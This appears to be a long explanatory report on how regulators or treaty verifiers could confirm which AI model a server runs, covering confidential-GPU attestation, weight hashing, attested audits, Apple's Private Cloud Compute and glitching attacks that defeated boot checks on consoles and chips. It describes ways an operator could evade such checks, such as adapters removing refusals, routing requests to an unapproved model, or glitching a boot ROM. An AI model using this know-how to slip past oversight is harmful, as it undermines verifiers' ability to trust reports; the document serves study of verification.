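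Companies have started to combine the CPU's and GPU's reports. Intel offers "composite attestation", in which its service checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and returns both results in one token. The two sets of evidence are still collected independently. A 2026 IETF draft defines a common format for joint results from Intel's protected machines and Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In Nvidia's post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the customer releases secrets such as a model's decryption key only after the combined evidence has passed. The post describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a verifier would have to request it again to detect a later change of model.

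The claim that a server runs M therefore depends on two roots of trust, Nvidia's and either Intel's or AMD's. A failure of the CPU's root of trust is more damaging, because an operator who can forge the CPU's report can lie about the program and the weights even while the GPU's report is accurate. If only the GPU's root of trust fails, the CPU's report can still show that the CPU sent M to the GPU, but nobody can be sure what the GPU did with it.

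Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of the protected virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. They cite eight papers on security flaws in AMD's technology and four on flaws in Intel's, all since 2022. AMD and Intel can address such flaws with firmware updates if the owner installs them.

Gu and colleagues also tested the connection between the host and the GPU, and found that the H100's firewall hid most of the GPU's control registers from the host. They read all 4.2 million positions in the relevant address space with confidential mode off and on, and the share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%. Nvidia has not published what the 1,042 positions that remained readable do.

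On the main command channel, the contents of commands were encrypted, but much of the information used to organise them was not. An attacker on the host could reorder, repeat or omit commands. The 2025 paper described the consequence of a similar weakness in another channel as denial of service, which Nvidia's threat model excludes. The 2026 paper called it a partial loss of integrity, which the threat model is supposed to prevent. None of these experiments forged a report or replaced a model's weights. The researchers disclosed their findings to Nvidia.

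Performance is less of an obstacle to requiring confidential mode, at least on Nvidia's figures. The company ran Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on a Blackwell server with the mode on and off. Turning it on reduced output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests.

### From one GPU to a rack

The first software releases could attach only one confidential GPU to a protected machine, which is too few for a large model. For example, the weights of Qwen 3.5 take up about 397 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, as in Nvidia's test. The type of H100 that Gu and colleagues used has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need at least five.

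Nvidia's first answer was Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. It assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one protected machine. It encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPUs, but not data travelling between the GPUs. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who could intercept the links between GPUs might read the data or tamper with it. This risk may be acceptable to a tenant in a well-guarded data centre, but it is more serious for a verifier, because the suspected party controls the building.

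Blackwell adds hardware that encrypts the links between GPUs, but software support came later. The August 2025 white paper describes a protected machine with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted links, but that month's release notes from Nvidia (2025) list Blackwell only with a single GPU. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with a newer driver, and Nvidia's 2026 post lists the feature as supported.

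With Vera Rubin, Nvidia is extending the protected environment to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Nvidia makes these CPUs itself, so a verifier would no longer depend on Intel or AMD. That is simpler, but a mistake by Nvidia, or its cooperation with a government, could affect the evidence from both the CPUs and the GPUs.

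Attesting the rack as a unit is harder than encrypting it. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) say that attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system is a challenge. They mention extending attestation to "fleet intelligence", Nvidia's software for keeping track of GPUs, and discuss how hard it is to bind separate components so that an attacker cannot relay a report or substitute a part. Relaying a report is one of the basic ways to mislead a verifier even with a single machine, and a rack has over a hundred processors whose reports someone could mix up.

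The illegal training run in Shavit's calculation used about 3,800 H100s, which would fill 475 eight-GPU servers. Even with a perfect firmware report from every server, the verifier would have no direct evidence that the servers had worked on the same model. The reports also would not reveal any servers the owner had not declared.

### Physical attacks outside the design

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the design is meant to withstand "basic" physical attacks. Their example is an interposer, a device inserted into the connection between two components to read the data passing through. They place "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope. They do not define "sophisticated", and they never mention glitching.

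One sophisticated attack would be to open the GPU's package and probe the connections between the processor and its memory. Gu and colleagues reported in 2025 that the threat model excludes this attack as highly impractical, and added in 2026 that it would probably destroy the chip. Because the threat model excludes it, the GPU does not encrypt the data in its own memory while it is working.

This reasoning makes sense for a cloud company, where a dishonest technician would struggle to take a GPU apart unnoticed, but it applies poorly to a government that can spare GPUs for experiments. Glitching requires physical access and goes well beyond reading data on a connection, so it is probably among the attacks Nvidia excludes, though only Nvidia could confirm that. In any case, Nvidia has not promised that these GPUs will resist it. Even the basic attacks have caused problems. TEE.fail, an attack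 published in 2025, used a memory interposer to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD CPUs. It did not break the GPU's own key, but it let an attacker forge the CPU evidence that Nvidia's confidential mode depends on.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a demonstration of glitching against the boot process of a data-centre GPU. Researchers present some hardware attacks only in conference talks, so an obscure one may exist. The closest published result is *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), in which Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues defeated the boot security of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor for cars and other embedded uses.

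Other reported attacks on Nvidia GPUs involve different hardware from the H100, so they are not direct counterexamples. InfoQ's *New Rowhammer Attacks on NVIDIA GPUs Enable Full System Takeover* (2026) covers attacks that corrupt data in GDDR6 graphics memory and can give the attacker control of the whole computer. They target memory while the machine is running, and the H100 uses a different type of memory. In 2023 TechPowerUp reported on two software tools that bypassed the firmware signature checks on many of Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards. The bypass worked only on cards up to the RTX 20 series, which is older than Hopper.

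It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of a published glitch is. Wang and Oswald, in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), observe that researchers often use physical glitching against CPUs, while fault attacks on GPUs frequently use power controls that software can reach. The boot process of a data-centre GPU may be difficult to glitch, or few people may have tried, since the hardware is expensive for a university laboratory and its firmware is closed. A government that succeeded would also have good reason not to publish.

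## Attested audits and Apple's cloud servers: tying a report to a particular model

Neither the ordinary boot process nor an Nvidia GPU's signed report includes a measurement of the AI model. The program that runs the model can add one by hashing the weight files before loading them and including the hash in the record that the chip signs. If the hardware is intact, a verifier can then tell one model from another.

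### Adding the weights to the report

The example machine with four components finished starting up with 33 in its register, whichever model it then ran. Suppose its model-running program now hashes the model's weights and extends the register with the result. The evaluators who tested M hashed their own copy of its weights and got 58, while N's weights hash to 71. The toy rule for extending the register is still to triple the old value, add the new hash and keep the last two digits.

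| What the operator does | Program's hash | Register after the program | Hash recorded for the weights | Final register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs M | 31 | 33 | 58 | 57 |
| Runs N | 31 | 33 | 71 | 70 |
| Runs N, with a program altered to record M's hash | 32 | 34 | 58 | 60 |

The verifier expects 57, so both attempts to run N fail. In the last row, the operator records a false hash for the weights, but the kernel had measured the altered program before running it.

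A final value of 57 shows that the machine is running M only if all of the following are true:

- The chip is genuine, it made no errors while it checked and measured its first code, and nobody has copied its attestation key. If a GPU does the computing, the same goes for the GPU.
- Everything that started before the model-running program recorded accurate measurements.
- The program hashes every weight file, and hashes the same bytes that it goes on to use. If it hashes a file and later reads it from the disk again, the operator can swap the file in between.
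- The program answers users with those weights and cannot load any others, even disguised as ordinary data.
- Someone the verifier trusts has read the program's source code and confirmed that it compiles to the program whose hash is 31.
- 58 really is the hash of the weights that the evaluators tested.
- The report comes from the machine that is answering users, and the verifier knows about all the other machines that do so.

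Baker and colleagues did not solve the problem of an owner who disguises one model as data for another. The problem is hard in their setting because the approved system software has to supervise whatever code the owner supplies. A verifier has much less to detect if it approves a single model-running program that can load one model and nothing else. But the owner then needs permission for every update to that program, and AI companies update such programs often.

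### A safety test inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a working version of this comparison, linked to the results of an evaluation. The system is meant for cases where a company does not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor does not want to give the company the test questions because the company could train its model to pass them. Each side encrypts its secrets and sends them to a TEE on a third party's server.

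1. The TEE starts from a public software image, generates a new key pair, and signs a report containing its measurements and the public key. The company checks the report and encrypts its model to that key. If the model is too large to test, the TEE makes a smaller version and signs a record that links the hashes of the two.
2. For the audit, a new TEE receives the model from the company, and the test code and questions from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither a malicious model nor malicious test code can interfere with the rest of the TEE. It releases one overall result, signed together with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes this record in a public log.
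3. To serve users, another TEE fetches the records from the log, and the company loads its model. If the model's hash doesn't match the records, the TEE stops. Otherwise each user encrypts a prompt to the TEE and gets back an answer, with a signature that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

Signing each answer also makes it much harder to relay reports, because an operator cannot get a compliant server to sign an answer that N produced somewhere else. But users can check only the answers they receive, so the company could still run N for its own staff, or for customers who do not ask for signatures.

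The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model with public weights, in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's type of TEE. These enclaves had no GPU and limited memory, so the researchers quantised the model, storing each weight in four bits instead of the usual 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; a test of summarising; and ToxicChat, which tests whether a model produces toxic replies and is the only one of the three about safety in the ordinary sense.

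The enclave itself made little difference to the scores. On MMLU, the quantised model got 51.4% right inside the enclave and 52.6% on a similar machine without one. The 16-bit model got 58.9% on a GPU. In the enclave, 2.4% of replies were toxic, compared with 2.6% on the GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues report that using the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but their own prices imply about 48 times as much, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) compared with $0.12. The 21.7 figure matches the price for an ordinary CPU with no enclave, $2.61. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU. They expect that a version using confidential GPUs might cost as little as five times as much as ordinary GPU use, and Nvidia's measurements of its own confidential mode suggest that the multiple may be lower still.

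As Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, everyone involved has to trust the maker of the TEE. In the prototype, that maker was Amazon, which also runs the data centre. They suggest repeating each step on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can later choose which signature to believe. This makes a false result less likely to go unnoticed, but it puts the weights and the test questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs would expose them.

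Quantisation also creates a loophole. The signed record of the conversion is meant to let a company deploy the full model while the audit covers only the smaller version. It proves that the TEE made one from the other, but not that they behave alike. The two versions scored 7.5 percentage points apart on MMLU, partly, according to the paper, because of other differences in the set-up. A company that knew how the auditor would quantise its model could try to train in behaviour that appeared only at full precision. A regulator would do better to require evaluators to test the version users will get.

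### Apple's public log

Apple has run a related system, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), commercially since 2024. It handles requests to Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed PCC to keep users' data private, even from its own staff, and not to prove which model answered, but the company has dealt with several of the problems such a proof would involve.

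*Private Cloud Compute*, the technical overview Apple published at the launch, describes custom servers with the same hardware security as an iPhone. In Apple devices generally, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave has its own boot ROM, which checks the signature on its firmware. If the signature is invalid, the Secure Enclave cannot be used until the next reset. Apple says that on newer chips the boot ROM also locks a hash of that firmware into a dedicated register. It says the reports that the Secure Enclave signs include hashes of its own firmware, the device's other firmware and the operating system, along with a code that shows the report is fresh.

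A PCC server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The server also has no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and make changes. These restrictions make what the server is running a month later less likely to differ from what it measured at start-up, at least for code.

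Apple also publishes the measurements of all this code in a public, append-only log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks that the server's signed measurements match a release in the log, and it encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. Apple therefore cannot secretly route one person's requests to a special version of the software, because the phone would not send them to a server running a version not in the log. A treaty verifier could use a log like this for its reference values, since both sides would see the same list and neither could quietly change an old entry.

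Outsiders can download the software behind each entry and run it on a Mac. Apple has up to 90 days to publish it, so phones may rely on a release for almost that long before independent researchers can examine it. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple releases only part of the source code and that nobody outside the company can rebuild the programs from it. Researchers can confirm which program a server is running, but they have to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does.

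### Which model is Apple running?

Model files get less public scrutiny than code. Apple writes that these files have the same integrity protection as a Mac's system volume, in which a tree of hashes leads up to one signed value. A server should therefore reject a weight file that an intruder has altered. Like secure boot, this protection shows that Apple approved the file without showing outsiders which file it is. Apple's list of transparency commitments covers the measurements of all code but does not mention weights. The tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let researchers try the server software with "demonstration models".

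If Apple had promised a regulator to run only M, Apple could still approve N as well and switch to it, and those commitments don't guarantee that the log would reveal the change. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that a log of measurements makes it harder to replace a release secretly but does not prove how each program, setting or model in that release treats users' data.

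Dittmar and colleagues tested the model from December 2025 to early March 2026. Apple announced a new one in January, so they needed to know whether the model they were testing had changed. They repeated some of their questions, got the same answers, and concluded that it had not. This evidence comes from the model's outputs and doesn't depend on the server's chip. The requests from their Mac specified a model, "instruct\_server\_v1.base", but Apple could replace the weights and keep the name.

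They also found that the running service differed from the published code. The code checks the signature of an access token that each device sends with its request, but the server still accepted a request after they overwrote the signature with zeros, so the check appeared to be inactive. Similarly, a verifier might read code that compares hashes of a model's weights and not learn that a setting had switched the comparison off. A revised contents page for Apple's security guide, copied by ConductAtlas, lists settings and downloaded files that operators can use to manage a running server's behaviour. A verifier would need those measured too.

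### Checking the servers themselves

Apple's hardware inspections may be the part of PCC most worth copying. During manufacture, Apple inventories each server's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, while a third-party observer watches. The server gets a certificate for its keys only after these checks, and phones won't send data to a server without one. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this process.

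Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access could defeat some of the hardware's protections. It relies on the inspections to make attacks on many servers expensive and easy to notice. It also prevents anyone from directing a particular person's requests to a particular server, so an attacker who has broken into one cannot choose whose data to read. This second defence protects privacy but doesn't help a regulator. The inspections would help only if the regulator ran them and kept running them after the servers were installed, because an owner who wants to cheat can wait until the inspectors leave.

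In the original PCC, Apple makes the chips, approves the software, issues the certificates and runs the servers. *OpenPcc* (2026) objects that this makes the operator and the root of trust essentially the same party, so outsiders have no independent way to check for a flaw in Apple's hardware or cheating by an Apple insider. This would rule the design out for a regulator checking on Apple.

In June 2026 Apple began to extend PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Nvidia's confidential GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. If a compromised component could leak users' data, its attestation has to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so that an attacker who had broken only Intel's, for example, should not be able to forge the whole report. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger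 of all the Google hardware in the service, much like the chip register that O'Gara and colleagues proposed. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

Other AI companies have published less. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a design for protecting users' data and the model, and Google has a service called Private AI Compute. *OpenPcc* reports that neither company has released the programs or the source code, so their claims are difficult to test.

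The OpenPcc prototype is a better comparison for Apple's system, although it comes from researchers and has no commercial users. It runs on hardware that anyone can buy, an Intel CPU with TDX and an Nvidia H100, so the companies that vouch for the hardware don't run the service. Anyone can rebuild its software from the source code and check that the hashes match. When running Llama 3 8B, it added less than 10% to the GPU's computing time for each request, not counting the overhead of the TEEs themselves.

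*OpenPcc* judges such systems by seven properties, including encryption, deletion of data and whether outsiders can rebuild the software. None of them concerns which weights the server has loaded. A privacy system does not need such a property, because a user's data can be just as safe with N as with M. A regulator, however, could not adopt even the most open of these designs without adding a measurement of the model.

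### When is it still the same model?

A regulator that has added that measurement and trusts the hardware completely still has to decide what counts as M. A hash of the weight files is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others.

| Change | Does the weight hash change? | What a wider measurement could do |
|---|---|---|
| New file format, or weights split across more files | Yes | Hash the numbers themselves in an agreed order |
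| Quantisation | Yes | Sign a record of the conversion, though the new version needs its own test |
| Adapter | No | Hash every adapter file |
| Company's system prompt | No | Hash the text |
| Customer's own instructions | No | Record a hash for each request, with no reference value to compare it with |
| Output filters and other settings | No | Hash the settings |
| Tool on the same server | No | Hash the tool's code |
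| Tool on another company's server | No | Require a report from that server too |
| Router that chooses between models | No | Sign each answer along with the hash of the model that produced it |

A hash that is too strict mainly causes inconvenience. If an engineer saves M in a new format, the hash changes even though the weights don't, and the company has to explain the mismatch. Hashing the weights in an agreed order prevents most of these false alarms, but not all. Someone could still reorder a vast number of a large model's internal parts without changing the result, just as 3a + 5b equals 5b + 3a. A verifier can reasonably refuse to accept a reordered model until the company registers its new hash.

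The lenient cases are more dangerous, because the verifier sees a match. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. In a common design, the program replaces a large grid of weights W with

W + B × A

where B and A are much narrower grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the adapter needs only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The file containing W stays exactly as it was, so its hash still matches, while the adapter may have trained away the model's refusals. The requests that Dittmar and colleagues examined have an entry for an adapter separate from the one for the model, so a verifier of a system like Apple's would have to measure both.

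Changing only the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's words, can also change a model's behaviour. Dittmar and colleagues gave Apple's model job applications that were identical except for the candidates' names, and it replied that it could not choose between them. When they changed the system prompt to require a choice, it picked whichever candidate came first. The company's standard prompt is easy to hash, but many AI companies also let business customers write their own instructions, and no evaluator will have tested all of those.

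Tools are harder to cover. If a model can run code or search the web, what it can do depends partly on software outside its weights. The program can hash a tool that runs on the same server, but a search engine belongs to someone else and changes constantly, and its owner has no reason to attest anything. Even a complete list of approved tools would leave some risk. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) warns that a series of authorised steps can produce an outcome that nobody approved.

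Routing is a problem because the choice of model may happen outside the measured machine. In PCC, the equipment that distributes requests to servers runs outside the protected boundary. An AI company could send easy questions to M and difficult ones to N, and every report from M's server would still be accurate. Any user who checked the signed answers in *Attestable Audits* would detect this. They would also detect an answer that M drafted and N rewrote, because the signature would no longer match the text.

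A measured program could combine most of these items into one value:

system hash = H(weights || adapters || system prompt || settings || tools)

A report that listed the hashes separately would let a verifier see which item had changed. Either way, the operator would need a new reference value for every change. AI companies revise system prompts and settings far more often than they release models, and a regulator that demanded a new evaluation each time would soon have a backlog. It could approve some kinds of change automatically, such as a new system prompt, and require new tests for others, such as a new adapter. The hashes can't show which changes are harmless, since correcting a typo in the system prompt and adding an instruction to ignore the safety rules would each produce a completely different value.

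## Consumer devices whose boot checks were glitched: Xbox One, Tegra X2 and RP2350

Hashing the weights, adapters and settings achieves little if the chip made an error while checking and measuring its first code. Researchers have deliberately caused such errors in consumer products. The most relevant is the original Xbox One, a games console that Microsoft built to withstand attacks by its owners.

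Microsoft wants the console to run only approved software, even though its player may want to run pirated games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a report on a conference where Microsoft's Tony Chen spoke, compares this task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory that still has to open easily for anyone with the right key. A verifier is in a similar position to Microsoft, although the player is usually a hobbyist and a prover might be a government.

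In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) described the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4, which had been on sale for almost six years, as the first consoles that nobody had modified to play pirated games. According to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*, people considered the PlayStation 4 jailbroken by 2016, so Chen may have been using a stricter definition. The Xbox One, released in November 2013, was not hacked until 2026.

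### What Microsoft had built

Microsoft and AMD designed a custom chip for the console. A small security processor on that chip starts before everything else, and its boot ROM is the first code to run. Chen's team assumed that an attacker could tamper with anything the chip read from outside, including the contents of the main memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the talk abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) and a forum summary by a user called mike_hearn between them describe these defences:

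- The boot ROM had only about 19 kilobytes of executable code. Microsoft wrote it in-house and reviewed it heavily, and mike_hearn writes that it has no bugs at all.
- The next stage had to pass two signature checks, which used different types of cryptography.
- The processor isolated parts of its memory, so that an error in one part of the start-up could do only limited damage elsewhere.
- Error-correcting codes protected instructions on their way from memory to the processor.
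- Microsoft had disabled the debugging connections and progress signals that engineers normally use to follow a start-up.
- Random delays made it hard for an attacker to know what the processor was doing at any moment.
- The code kept a running hash of the steps it had carried out, in order to notice if it had skipped one.
- Each later layer of software had its own protection, with keys that changed between versions, so breaking one version did not help with the next.

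The code never leaked, and according to mike_hearn, someone had to recover it by photographing the chip under an electron microscope and reading the bits by eye.

Microsoft had good reason to expect glitching. Bittner and colleagues recount how attackers disturbed the processor's reset signal on its previous console, the Xbox 360, to skip the signature check on the second boot stage. The Thinkst abstract describes the Xbox One's boot ROM as code that should withstand several well-aimed glitches from a persistent attacker with physical access. Nvidia promises much less for its confidential GPUs, which it does not design to resist "sophisticated physical attacks".

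### What control of the boot ROM gave

In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the Xbox One, called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference. It requires physically modifying the console and landing two glitches during the same start-up. Together, the glitches turn off memory isolation and let the attacker's code take full control of the security processor. According to Semiconductor Engineering, this happens before the processor has derived its keys or enforced any signatures.

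The attacker then controls everything that starts later. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) relays that the attack allows unsigned code to run at every level, including the operating system and the hypervisor beneath it. The attacker can also decrypt the console's firmware and games. TechSpot calls the attack the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defences.

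Microsoft cannot repair these consoles with an update. It can replace every boot stage from the second onwards, but the boot ROM that checks the second stage is part of the silicon. The changing keys protect against someone who has broken one version of the later software, but not against an attacker who controls the processor on which each new version starts.

The consequences for remote checking are less clear. The Xbox One proves to Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service, that it is a genuine console in a secure state. This is one of the closer consumer equivalents of the attestation that governments might want from AI chips. In his summary, mike_hearn writes that an attacker who controls the boot ROM can do anything without being detected remotely, except that Xbox Live can still identify the console as a 2013 model. In a later, more cautious reply, he says that Microsoft could still detect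 altered consoles, though less reliably, and that the attacker would be in a "constant game of catch-up".

His second answer seems safer. Gaasedelen demonstrated control of the console, but getting Xbox Live to accept a false proof would be a separate result. An attacker would need to produce the evidence the service expects and keep doing so as Microsoft changed its checks. But Microsoft would be trying to detect cheating through a console whose lowest layer could send it false information.

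A verifier that could no longer trust reports from such a machine could still refuse all machines of that hardware model. Microsoft could exclude every 2013 Xbox One from Xbox Live, but that would also shut out honest owners. A treaty verifier could likewise reject reports from a flawed generation of AI chips. It would then face the replacement costs that Baker and colleagues warned of, or need another way to check the chips.

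### One success in 10,000 attempts, or in a million

Accounts of the attack's reliability differ by a factor of 100. Semiconductor Engineering gives each of the two glitches a success rate of about 1%, so the chance that both succeed in one start-up is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

This figure counts attempts made after the attacker has found working settings. The same article says finding them takes millions of trial runs. *The Unhackable Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026) instead gives a rate of roughly one in a million attempts and says success may take days of continuous runs. It does not specify which attempts it counts. The two figures would be compatible if the second included the search for working settings, but the second figure may be a looser estimate.

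In either case, the attacker can automate the attempts. If each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success if one glitch in 10,000 works, and about three million if one in a million works. After most failures, the attacker only has to restart the device and try again.

A low success rate protects Microsoft's business better than it would protect a treaty. Few players would wait hours or days for a console to start, and *The Unhackable Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* concludes that modified consoles are unlikely to become widespread. An owner who wanted to deceive a verifier might be far more patient. If a server restarted twice a year and each restart took a day of failed attempts, it would lose about half a percent of its working time.

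The attack also leaves evidence on the console's circuit board. Kotaku reports that an attacker has to solder a part to the board and remove others. An inspector could probably see this by comparing the board with photographs of an unmodified one, but might see nothing wrong if they examined only the processor or came after the owner had restored the board.

### Later Xbox models

Gaasedelen's result applies only to the model released in 2013. Kotaku reports that the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X remain secure "(for now)". Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) says the attack would survive any software fix, but a manufacturer can change the hardware in its next model.

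Microsoft appears to have designed the Xbox One X to resist glitching. In *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of slides for the company, Weston (2018) listed glitch protection against physical attacks as a feature of the console. He quoted an old rule of computer security, that a computer is no longer yours if a "bad guy" has unrestricted physical access to it, and replied, "We aspire to do more". The slides date from only a few months after the console went on sale and do not by themselves show how well the protection works.

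It is unclear which protections were active in the original console. According to the Thinkst abstract, Microsoft expected the boot ROM to detect irregularities in power, memory and the order of execution. But a commenter in the forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* wrote that the early models did not have their anti-glitching protections enabled, and that Gaasedelen surmised that later ones did. Another commenter in the thread thought the console's detection mechanisms had been active but insufficient. If the first commenter is right, the attack defeated the console's software defences and random delays, but it is little evidence of how well the hardware detectors would have worked.

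### An Nvidia chip for cars

Nvidia's Tegra X2, introduced in 2016, is a processor for embedded devices. It includes a small GPU but is a different kind of product from the company's data-centre GPUs. Versions of it went into Tesla's Autopilot hardware and Mercedes infotainment systems. Several groups had already used glitching on its predecessor, the Tegra X1 in the Nintendo Switch, either to read the protected boot ROM or to skip signature checks. Bittner and colleagues wanted to find out whether the X2 was also vulnerable.

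The researchers found that the Tegra X2 was vulnerable too. Nvidia had left a hidden bootloader in the boot ROM for its own testing but disabled it in the chips it sold. The researchers used cheap, widely available equipment to glitch the chip into starting this bootloader anyway, which let them run their own code with the highest privileges. They copied the whole boot ROM, along with secret keys that protected the next stage of firmware, and decrypted that stage.

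The first two successes came after about eight hours of automated attempts. After narrowing their search, the researchers could repeat the attack in less than ten seconds, and usually in less than two. Most of the effort therefore went into developing the attack, and anyone using the same method later could start from the finished version. The attack is also fast enough for an implant inside a device to run at every start-up without much delay. Bittner and colleagues mention a group that had built such an implant for the Switch.

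For a verifier, the most worrying consequence that the Tegra X2 researchers describe is that an attacker could disable the chip's security settings and then imitate the original system's behaviour. They did not demonstrate this on a car. They used a development kit that anyone can buy from Nvidia, and they describe their results as a basis for further attacks on particular products. They extracted keys that decrypt firmware but did not forge an attestation report, which would have required a key that signs attestations.

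Nvidia repeated the experiments and confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. That may well be true, since Bittner and colleagues found that leaked boot code for a revised version of the X1 had many of the recommended software protections that the X2 lacked.

Owners of existing X2 devices have fewer options. Fuses on the chip can be used to make small corrections to its boot ROM, but Nvidia has published nothing about this mechanism, and the researchers do not think firmware patches can easily prevent the attack. Nvidia suggested that device makers cover the sensitive parts of the circuit board with resistant glue and metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues replied that an attacker who needed to break only one device could move the chip to a custom board. A verifier therefore could not rely on sealing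 the original board alone.

### A prize for breaking the RP2350

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350 in August 2024 and paid people to break it. The chip is a cheap microcontroller, which is a small, self-contained processor. Microcontrollers often serve as the root of trust for a larger system (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, *Security through Transparency*, 2025). The RP2350 has secure boot, circuits that detect glitches, and a coprocessor that makes redundant checks.

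According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company hid a secret value in the RP2350's one-time-programmable memory, which also holds the chip's security settings and keys. It offered $10,000 to the first person who could retrieve the secret within a month. When nobody did, Raspberry Pi extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize, and it received four valid entries. The rules promised a single prize for the best attack, but the company paid each entrant the full $20,000.

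A fifth attack came from Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had commissioned to evaluate the chip. All five require physical access.

| Who | Kind of attack | Result | Remedy for existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Power fault | Restored disabled debugging and read the secret | None |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | Ran unsigned code | Disable the function that the attack exploits |
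| Kévin Courdesses | Laser fault | Got unsigned firmware past the signature check | None |
| IOActive, a security company | Ion-beam imaging of the memory | Recovered stored bits, but only as combined pairs | Store secrets in a form that this method cannot distinguish |
| Hextree (outside the contest) | Electromagnetic fault | Read and wrote memory that should have been locked | Disable the USB bootloader |

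Only four of these attacks caused faults. IOActive instead read the memory cells directly, which even a perfect glitch detector would not prevent. Raspberry Pi says IOActive has "almost" demonstrated full extraction, because its current method cannot tell which of two neighbouring cells holds a bit. Raspberry Pi believes the technique could work on other chips with the same type of memory.

One of the remedies, disabling the USB bootloader, also prevents the owner from updating the firmware over USB. For the two attacks without a remedy, Raspberry Pi said a future revision of the chip was likely to fix the problem. A new revision would not repair chips already in use, and a verifier relying on the fix would need to check which revision each device contained.

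Raspberry Pi then set a second challenge, to extract a key from an encryption routine it had hardened against attackers who measure the chip's power use. It extended the deadline in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2 into extra time*. Such attacks also matter for attestation, because a key can leak through power measurements even when the boot process works correctly.

### How well glitch detectors work

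The RP2350 provides better evidence about glitch detectors than the Xbox One, because Raspberry Pi commissioned a test of its detectors and published the results. Hextree found that the detectors, at their highest sensitivity, could catch many voltage glitches but still missed enough to make an attack feasible with some effort.

Attackers can also avoid the detectors. Courdesses built his laser equipment for that purpose, and Hextree's electromagnetic faults affected too small an area to disturb the detectors. The laser attack required grinding away part of the chip's package, which an inspector could see. Electromagnetic faults can be induced without touching the chip, so a visual inspection would be less likely to reveal them.

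The chip's other defences also had weaknesses. A check meant to detect power faults in the one-time-programmable memory could return the expected result even during a fault, which allowed Cullen's attack. In Muench's case, Raspberry Pi had added fault protection to the code that accepts a command, but the function that carries out the command relied on its input already being safe. Muench still needed several months and ran into many dead ends.

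Afterwards, Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how effective its detectors were, how hard it is to cause several faults when the timing is uncertain, and how much laser attacks cost. The second point is also relevant to the Xbox One, because Microsoft used random delays and Gaasedelen's attack needed two glitches in one start-up.

Bittner and colleagues had anticipated much of this in 2021. They saw promise in a detector patented by Nvidia, in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor one another. But they warned that some glitches might cause errors without triggering a given detector, and that electromagnetic attacks do not rely on the supply voltage. Software can repeat its most important checks, but nobody has a model of every error that a fault can cause. They recommended using both detectors and repeated checks, since neither can eliminate the risk.

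Another option is to run two processors in step and stop if their results differ. In the discussion below mike_hearn's summary, one user says the security processors in Nintendo's Switch 2 do this, and another asks whether an attacker could glitch both processors at once.

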